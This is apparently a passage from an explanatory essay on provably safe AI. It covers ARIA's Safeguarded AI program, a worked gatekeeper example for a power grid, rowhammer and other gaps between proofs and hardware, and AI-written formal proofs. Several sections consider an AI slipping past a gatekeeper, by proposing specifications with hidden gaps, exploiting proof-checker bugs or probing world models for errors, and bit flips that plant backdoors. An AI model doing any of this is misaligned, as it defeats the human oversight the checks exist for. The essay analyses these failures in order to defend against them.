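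- While both generators work, they can spare at least 5 megawatt-hours every half-hour to charge the battery.

The specification requires that, if both generators are working and the battery has enough energy at the start, the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most 1 in 10,000.

Replacing a generator for half an hour takes 40 megawatt-hours, and forecast errors can use another 5. The grid counts as "ready" if both generators work and the battery holds at least 45. The AI's proposal passes if it is expected to leave at least 50 in the battery. Even if the forecast is as wrong as the model allows, the battery will end with at least 45, so the grid will be ready again. Algebra shows that the battery also has enough if a generator fails partway through.

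Next comes the certificate, a mathematical object that makes the safety claim easy to check. In this example, it is a pair of formulas that limit the probability of a blackout in the next *n* half-hours:

$$R_n = \frac{n^2}{10^8} \;\text{ if the grid is ready}, \qquad S_n = \frac{n}{10^4} \;\text{ if it is recovering from one failure}$$

A day has 48 half-hours, so *R*₄₈ is 2,304 in 100 million, or about 1 in 43,000. That is well within the specification.

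The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found these formulas. It only has to confirm that each limit is high enough to cover everything that can happen in the next half-hour. With 48 half-hours left and the grid ready, there are three cases:

- Both generators fail, with a probability of at most 1 in 100 million, and the town has a blackout.
- One generator fails, with a probability of at most 2 in 10,000. The remaining risk is then at most *S*₄₇, or 47 in 10,000, which adds 94 in 100 million.
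- Neither fails, and the remaining risk is at most *R*₄₇, or 2,209 in 100 million.

The total is 1 + 94 + 2,209 = 2,304 in 100 million, which equals *R*₄₈. The same calculation works for every *n*, because 1 + 2(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1)² = *n*². While the grid is recovering, the other generator has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and if it doesn't fail, the remaining risk is at most 47 in 10,000. These bounds add up to 48 in 10,000, which is *S*₄₈.

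Suppose the battery holds 70 megawatt-hours and the AI proposes to sell 15. That would leave 55, so the proposal passes. If the AI proposes to sell 30, only 40 would remain, so the system rejects the proposal and switches to a backup controller, which sells nothing and charges the battery whenever it holds less than 50. The backup makes less money, but it always has an acceptable action.

A monitor also compares the world model with what is happening. If demand is 14 megawatts above the forecast, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies, so the monitor switches to the backup too. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup like this because people often can't just turn off a failing controller.

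They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control. This makes the proof easier and leaves less time for the model to go wrong. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in each half-hour, the probability that the guarantee holds for a day is at least 0.9999⁴⁸, or about 99.5 percent. The remaining 0.5 percent is about 200 times the risk in the certificate, so most of the danger could come from errors in the model, such as ignoring storms that disable both generators.

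The AI in this example can be any neural network with any goals, because the system checks each proposal before acting on it. Engineers could instead prove in advance that the network makes only acceptable proposals. That would save time during operation but bring back the difficulty of verifying large networks.

Real grids have far too many parts for two short formulas to work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research program at ARIA, Ammann suggests training neural networks to act as certificates. A network would compute the numbers that the formulas give here. A checker would still have to confirm those numbers for every state of the grid, so this approach could also run into the limits of network verification.

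### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA has committed £59 million to making this approach practical. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, didn't expect to prove an AGI safe as a whole. In November 2023, Dalrymple wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. People could probably still use such an AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks, and then to find solutions that a checker could certify.

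*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within limits people had agreed on. The research program would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and then try the result on real problems. Each part was meant to refute a common objection: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe AI couldn't compete with other AIs, and that nobody would use it.

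The plan was also a response to the race to build AGI. Dalrymple hoped to show that AI used only with such guarantees could provide more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He also hoped it could protect humanity from rogue AIs within 15 years. Countries and companies might then agree to wait, since they would earn something in the meantime and wouldn't have to wait forever.

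By April 2025, nine British teams had funding to apply the idea in safety-critical settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project concerned the power grid. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, and funded up to five teams to develop full proposals.

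ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the program had planned to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, one colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

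ARIA then dropped the next stage of the work on physical systems such as grids, on which it had planned to spend £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024). That stage was meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. It was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had disproved this. The teams already at work could finish their projects.

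Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new direction in May 2026. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA wants large groups of AI agents to use them to write and check proofs. The first applications would be in cybersecurity, followed by grids, transport and medical devices as the tools improved.

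Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because software is much easier to model than a society, and attackers are already using AI. A program run by DARPA, the American military research agency, has already put formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing the proofs by hand took too much work for large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce that work.

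*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million fund for this work. Teams work in eight-week cycles so they can raise their ambitions as AI improves, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. ARIA has chosen eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices.

In August 2026, ARIA moved the program into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere as part of an administrative regrouping. ARIA says the beliefs set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* still hold, and no active project lost funding. The program is due to end in late 2027.

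ARIA cancelled the main demonstration before anyone attempted it, so none of this is strong evidence that gatekeepers can't work. It is better evidence about timing, because Dalrymple's plan allowed up to 15 years, and less than two years after its publication, companies had released AI powerful enough to undermine one of its main assumptions.

### What the proof no longer covers

Guaranteed Safe AI keeps the small checker and the rule that the proof comes before the action. The guarantee covers every case within the world model and holds whether or not the AI suspects a test. The approach also avoids much of the trouble with self-modification. An AI behind a gatekeeper can rewrite itself any number of times, because each new version has to satisfy the same checker. No version has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The problem returns only if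 the AI's output is another AI that people intend to run without a gatekeeper.

People give up any assurance about what the AI is trying to do. The town's controller could keep the risk of a blackout low while driving up the price of electricity, because the specification doesn't cover prices. Engineers could add a price limit, but a badly motivated AI would still choose whichever permitted plan suited it best. If they added limits on every kind of harm that matters, they would eventually be back to writing a level 7 specification.

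For open-ended tasks, even a modest specification may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler proxy for harm, such as a list of banned topics, would leave gaps for a capable AI to find.

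Including people in the world model causes a similar problem. If the model allows readers of an AI's essay to react in any way, some of those reactions are harmful, so no essay can be proved safe. If the model allows only sensible reactions, many essays can be proved safe, but the proof no longer covers essays that manipulate their readers. An essay-writing AI would need a model of how real people respond to persuasion. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an understandable and highly accurate model of human behavior may be impossible, and that such a model would itself be an AGI.

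They do offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome gets a value from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome than that. Suppose the default is 0.8 and an action produces 0.5. The action is harmful if another action would have produced 0.7, but not if every alternative would also have produced 0.5.

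Someone still has to choose the values and the default. In his plan for ARIA, Dalrymple suggested limiting the chance that an AI injures someone who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. That works for a new controller that operators can leave switched off. Once the AI runs the grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost any action would look harmless in comparison. The specification would then need a different baseline, such as what the backup controller would have done.

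The approach also still depends partly on whether the AI is aligned. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but the same AIs are supposed to help write the world models and specifications. An AI could propose a specification with a subtle gap and then correctly prove that its plan meets that specification. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. One of Ammann's open questions is how much help people can get from AI agents that may not be aligned or reliable.

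A gatekeeper also doesn't protect against an AGI that someone else runs without one. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful chips would run only programs that have a proof of safety. That would require even broader international agreement than the one Ammann now considers less likely.

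## The gap between a proof and the physical world

A gatekeeper can protect people only if its world model is right. A proof about an AI's motives also depends on a description of the chips that run the AI. If that description is wrong, people may come to harm even though the proof is valid and the specification is sensible. Cryptographers have had this problem since the 1970s, because attackers look for whatever a proof leaves out.

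### "Provably secure" encryption

MIRI's 2013 article on proofs uses encryption as its main cautionary example. Michael Rabin's system turns a message into a number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. The message's owner decrypts it by finding a square root of the remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the two prime factors of *n*. Breaking the system is provably as hard as factoring *n*.

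Not long afterwards, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. For example, if *n* is 77, which is 7 × 11, the attacker could pick 10, square it to get 100, and send the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. The owner can't tell which of the four square roots of 23 modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67) the attacker started with. If the owner's machine returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7. If it returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again with a new number.

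Rabin's theorem is still true. Its proof uses this same calculation to turn any method of decrypting into a method of factoring, and the owner's machine is a method of decrypting. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can get the owner to decrypt messages for them.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure how much power a computer uses, or the radiation it gives off, while it works with a secret key. Security proofs usually treat encryption as a mathematical function, which leaves out physical effects such as power use.

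Cryptographers can add each of these attacks to their definitions once they know about it. The field improved by learning from failure in this way, but advocates of the proof-checked strategy think people can't rely on that process with an AGI.

### Rowhammer

Yudkowsky no longer asks for a proof. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Their example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory.

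Nearly every proof about a program assumes that writing to one place in memory leaves every other place unchanged. If *M* is the memory, *a* and *b* are two addresses and *v* is a value, the assumption is

$$\text{read}(\text{write}(M, a, v),\, b) = \text{read}(M, b) \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b$$

A real memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The charges leak, so the chip has to refresh them regularly. The cells form rows, and the chip activates a whole row whenever a program reads or writes part of it. As *JENGA* (2026) explains, activating a row too many times between refreshes can flip bits in nearby rows, though usually only some cells are vulnerable. A program can therefore change memory that it never writes to and has no permission to use.

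Suppose the drug pump runs exactly the program in the proof, and its stored total is 96 units, or 1100000 in binary. Another program on the same computer then repeatedly accesses the memory rows next to the one holding that total. If this flips the leading 1 to 0, the stored total becomes 32. The pump then allows another 68 units before reaching its limit of 100, and the patient receives 164.

Researchers disclosed the rowhammer effect in 2014, and *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) lists attacks that have used it since. In 2015 security researchers used it to gain control of an operating system, and others later triggered it from JavaScript, the language of web pages. In 2022 researchers used it to recover the secret key of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that has a security proof. Attacks published in 2026 start from GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

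Neural networks are vulnerable too. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) cites one attack that degrades a network by flipping a chosen series of bits and another that plants a backdoor. This matters for the proof-checked strategy because an AI's goals would also be stored as bits in memory. A theorem that the AI never rewrites its goals would not cover changes to those goals caused by bit flips.

Engineers can repair the assumption by adding a condition, such as a limit on how often a row is activated between refreshes, and building memory that counts activations and enforces the limit. But in 2023 researchers described RowPress, a related effect that makes the disturbance worse, and in 2025 they described ColumnDisturb, which acts along a chip's columns. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes new defenses against ColumnDisturb. A defense can also break a different assumption. *JENGA* describes how attackers can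 exploit the activation counters to disrupt the timing of systems that must always meet deadlines.

### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a more general case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He starts with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to rule out bugs in the landing software. Their guarantee didn't cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

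Proving more than this would require exact rules for whatever the AI can affect. Dickson thinks people are nowhere near having such rules for biology or society. He argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

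Society may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's makers can't know who will read its answers. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

A proof about the physical world would need data on starting conditions as well as complete rules. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson expected AI to help with the proofs well before it could supply missing rules and measurements like these.

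A guarantee can also become outdated. A proof about a DNA synthesizer describes a particular design, and somebody has to confirm that the actual machine matches it, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. The machine can stop matching the design when a part wears out or someone tampers with it, so Dickson thinks such guarantees would require continuous inspection. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which system is answering.

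Dickson is right that no proof covers parts of the world that nobody has modeled. But he overstates the difficulty by assuming that every useful proof about DNA requires simulating a body. A commenter pointed out that advocates had also proposed a synthesizer that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That much narrower proof would need a description of the machine and a list of sequences, but no model of a body.

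### Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless

*Provably safe systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, describes synthesizers that refuse to work without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, criticizes this example in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in people does, and an exact prediction would also require quantum chemistry.

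His broader complaint is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone who doubted that an AI was safe now has to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author the paper that introduced Guaranteed Safe AI. He considers safety a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the AI, and he challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research.

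In the discussion of Dickson's post, a programmer who likes the idea of proof-carrying code explained why harmlessness is so hard to prove. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to a database on another computer, and their exact sequence triggers an unknown bug. The program has done everything its makers wanted. To prove in advance that it would cause no damage, they would have needed a description of every other program it might affect, including their undiscovered bugs.

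The pump's theorem avoids this difficulty because it concerns only how much one pump delivers. A theorem that something is harmless has to rule out every chain of effects, however long, that ends in harm. People could in principle at least describe each link exactly for software, but the effects of DNA run through cells, bodies and ecosystems, and a proof can rule out only the effects that its model includes.

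### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro answered that critics had misread him and Tegmark. Their claim was that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws that powerful AIs will find, not that formal methods can guarantee any property people want.

On DNA, he said that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesizer would make only those. They had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are harmless. Engineers could prove that the synthesizer makes only listed sequences without using any biology, and this limit would stop a rogue AI from ordering an unlisted virus. However, the board's decisions would rest on experiments and expert judgment, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence. The list could also contain pieces that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

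In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects that he wrote with Ben Goldhaber and that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, Omohundro argued that a proof only has to put bounds on what a system can do, without simulating it. In the discussion of Dickson's post, he gave the example of a weight bouncing on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, speed *v* and distance *x* from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness *k*, the total energy

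$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes. The term with *v* can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter and an energy of 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 centimeters of its resting point forever, and nobody has to calculate its path.

This bound counters Dickson's assumption that precise guarantees require precise simulations, but it still depends on a model in which nobody pushes the weight and the spring doesn't wear out. A critic doubted that anything as neat exists for a neural network the size of a brain. Omohundro agreed that the behavior of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, and said people should constrain what such systems can do.

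Omohundro also wanted engineers to design machines and infrastructure to suit the proofs. Engineers already have detailed rules for safe bridges, and a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows them. A critic replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit what they leave out. Omohundro accepted that current practice wouldn't withstand such a designer. In his comments on the project list, he warned that an attacker might alter how a factory makes steel beams so that engineers' usual figures no longer apply. Formal models would therefore have to include weaknesses in their own assumptions.

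Wei Dai, who had worked on security proofs in cryptography, asked whether any expert thought people could soon define the attacks that such models must cover. Cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler concepts. Omohundro thought people should start this work now.

Omohundro believes that physicists already know the laws behind everything in everyday life. A critic answered that someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze couldn't work out how it freezes under pressure. Rowhammer, which breaks no known law of physics, illustrates how people can have the right laws and still miss one of their consequences.

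It is also not obvious how much detail the model should include. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed. Proving that such a ship will keep its power is trivial if the model is a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and impossible if the model is basic physics. Omohundro conceded that people can't prevent every physical failure, and aimed to bound the probability of failures, limit the damage and make it harder for attackers to cause them. This is a reasonable goal, but engineers would have to get those probabilities from measurements.

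His argument about attackers is more persuasive. As AI makes attackers better at finding rare inputs that testers missed, ordinary engineering will fail more often, and proofs will become more valuable wherever the models they rely on are good, as they are for much software. But attackers will also search for errors in world models, so his argument gives a reason to want proofs but doesn't show that they will hold.

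One project on the list, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, offered a small test of these ideas. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would design such a lock, prove it unpickable and make at least three copies by the end of 2026. A co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper took the bet, but later put the chance of winning below 10 percent because no relevant project had started. The low estimate reflects how little effort people have made more than what is possible, though a lock is far simpler than a DNA synthesizer or a power grid.

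### One in a billion, if the model is right

Suppose a proof shows that an AI will cause a catastrophe with a probability of at most one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that its world model omits something important. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to combine the two numbers. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

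$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The proof limits only *P*(*X* | *A*). If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is when the model is wrong, the only safe upper limit for *P*(*X* | not *A*) is 1. The total probability of catastrophe is then at most 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 1 × 0.01, or about 1 percent. A better proof that lowered the one in a billion to one in a trillion would still leave this upper limit at about 1 percent.

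This is an upper bound, and the real risk may be much lower, because a flawed model doesn't always lead to disaster:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | unknown | at most about 1 in 100 |

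Ord and colleagues use the numbers in the top row as an example. Even with those numbers, the overall risk is one in a million, a thousand times the argument's estimate of one in a billion.

The middle column matters most for AGI. A bridge can stand for a century despite an error in its designers' model, because the wind doesn't search for the error. An AI with bad goals might search for it, which would make the error much more likely to end in catastrophe. The same error might do little harm if the AI had good goals, but people rely on a gatekeeper because they can't be sure of the AI's goals.

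### Errors in proofs and checkers

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Formal proof improves only the chance that the calculation is correct. Suppose the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model has a 99 percent chance of being adequate, and the calculation has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 98.8 percent chance of being sound. A perfect proof checker would raise that to about 98.9 percent.

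In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking every step of their calculation by machine would have confirmed the wrong prediction.

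Ordinary mathematical proofs contain errors, and some of them matter. MIRI's article describes a digital signature scheme published in 2007 with a security proof. Two years later, other researchers easily broke the scheme because of a mistake in the four-page proof. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, collects many more cases and finds that a faulty proof usually has a true conclusion. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a review journal, reportedly thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong.

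A proof checker catches nearly all mistakes in a proof. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that one takes about 300 lines of Python. If a checker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of accepting a false proof and the world model has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, the error in the model is a thousand times more likely. The difference is smaller if an AI writes the proof and looks for a bug in the checker to exploit, as the Lean bugs of July 2026 would have allowed. But people can examine every line of a 300-line program, and they have no comparable way to examine everything a world model might have left out.

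### Evidence that could lower the 1 percent

Evidence that a model is complete has to come from the world, because no further proof within the model can show it. If the model also predicts small, common failures, engineers can check whether they happen as often as predicted. A grid model that predicts one generator failure a year is suspect if there are five. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the work and assigning a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

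Independent arguments also help, for the same reason a second proof checker does. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of missing something important and their errors are independent, both fail in only one case in 10,000. But if both assume that memory cells keep their values, and that assumption has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 percent, however much they differ otherwise.

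Physicists tried the same approach when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. They argued that such a black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous in a collider but harmless when cosmic rays produced it, and known physics suggests that it couldn't. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers a possible failure of the one before it. The last relies on observations of stars, so it doesn't depend entirely on theories about black holes.

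An error in the safety argument for an earlier collider survived expert review. Physicists had calculated that the risk of the collider destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 percent chance that the argument contains an error. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. After correcting for this, they estimated a lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

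Track records could give a more direct estimate of how often a verified system's model omits something serious. If engineers had deployed 300 comparable verified systems and found no such omission, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But none of those systems would have faced a superintelligent attacker, so the record might not apply to an AGI.

Formal proofs make this evidence easier to collect because they list their assumptions, which gives engineers something specific to test. Engineers can stress-test memory chips for years without running a dangerous AI, and *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) aims to use such measurements to estimate the probability that a whole system fails. The one-attempt argument is therefore weaker for the parts of a system than for the AGI itself.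 But people can test only for effects they have thought of, and computers had relied on DRAM for decades before researchers disclosed rowhammer.

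## What AI theorem provers change

For decades, even people who liked formal proof had a practical reason to avoid it, because experts needed years to verify a small program. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). It has 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person per year, a rate at which a ten-million-line program would take about 23,000 person-years. Anyone who proposed proving something about an entire AGI had to explain who would do the work.

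In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to remove this obstacle because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A proof checker rejects any invalid step a model makes up, so repeated failures do no harm as long as the model eventually succeeds.

Much of the progress in AI theorem proving happened within a year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been collaborating on the same task since 2024. In November 2026, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

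### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The clearest comparison with seL4 comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In it, researchers from Anthropic and the start-up Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

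The researchers avoided writing a new specification for each library by using its existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. A harness for a compression library might look like this:

```
harness(data):
    packed = compress(data)
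    assert decompress(packed) == data
```

A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows. The researchers instead turned each harness into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An input of that size can have over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> of them. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that some harnesses also check more ambitious properties. In the example, proving that the assertion never fails proves that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

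Claude's proofs are about the machine instructions that a RISC-V processor would run, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. Because the proofs are about machine instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that produces those instructions from source code. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this approach also allows one mathematical model of the processor to be used for programs in any language.

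The work took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, and at roughly 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions. The people who verified seL4 produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years.

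That comparison favors the AI, because it may need many more lines than an expert would to prove the same thing. The theorems are also weaker. seL4's proof establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while a theorem about a library may rule out only crashes and memory errors. The computing also cost money, and *Pre-QED* lists a lower cost per proof among the improvements still needed. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Even so, proofs of this kind of property now take far less human labor.

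OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them serious. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Suppose a library crashes only when a four-byte number in the input has one particular value. Purely random tests would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers choose their inputs more cleverly than that, but they can still miss it. Someone trying to prove that the library never crashes would have to deal with that value before they could complete the proof.

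The guarantees apply only to the parts of each library that the harnesses use, running as a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover errors caused by multithreading, code loaded at run time, or hardware faults, so a rowhammer attack could still change the program's memory. People also have to trust the mathematical models of the processor and Linux, as well as Rocq and the software and hardware it runs on.

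*Pre-QED* also questions whether fuzz harnesses make good specifications. In the compression example, suppose a programmer makes `compress` and `decompress` return their input unchanged. The assertion never fails and the theorem is true, but the library never makes a file smaller. A user would notice this immediately, but the proof checker can't detect it because the theorem doesn't require compressed files to be smaller.

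### The part people still have to read

Rocq has checked the 180 million lines, so people don't have to read them, but they still have to read the definitions that give each theorem its meaning. Two other projects from 2026 give an idea of how long those definitions are.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. The project contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Its most general theorem depends on 795 definitions totaling 6,660 lines, excluding outside components such as the processor model. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

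In both projects, the part people have to trust is about 0.4 percent as long as the whole. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 260 hours to read 26,000 lines and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 6.5 million.

Signal was a good target partly because cryptographers had already defined what it should do. For example, it should have forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues had an AI agent write the specifications under human guidance, and accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the specification people had approved. Full alignment has no definition for people to approve, and nobody knows how long one would be.

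### The case for working on alignment theory with AI

In a May 2026 essay, Yudhister Kumar argued that advances in mathematical AI give safety researchers a temporary advantage. Kumar expected nearly superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027, and thought AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research. If so, people's ability to verify and understand AI models will for a time grow faster than the models' capabilities. Kumar thought people were unprepared to use this period because they lacked tools for writing specifications and organizations able to spend large sums on the work. In Kumar's view, almost nobody was building anything that could turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety.

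The Riemann hypothesis supports the first part of the argument. The second part is weaker, because the models that prove theorems also write code and design experiments for AI companies, and mathematical skill helps with both. Even if mathematics stays ahead, faster proving helps people verify AI models only if there are theorems about those models to prove. Kumar put specifications first on the list of bottlenecks for this reason. ARIA's tools for writing and auditing specifications address part of this problem.

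Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors surveyed formal-methods experts in June 2026 about which work in their field is important and tractable for AI safety. The most important work isn't always tractable. Proving that a software library never crashes is now tractable and makes the computers that run AI harder to attack, but it doesn't affect an AI's goals. A proof of full alignment would matter far more, but nobody can state the theorem yet.

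Two new institutes want to work on the theory itself. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced in September that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars and working groups, and its first full research semester begins in January 2027. It will skip peer review when that would slow it down. One of Tsimerman's questions is how to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

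The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence was founded mainly by cryptographers. Shafi Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. They want to define safety properties in advance and design systems whose guarantees people can analyze before using the systems. They also want to find out which guarantees are impossible, and whether a guarantee about one component still holds when people combine that component with other models, tools and institutions.

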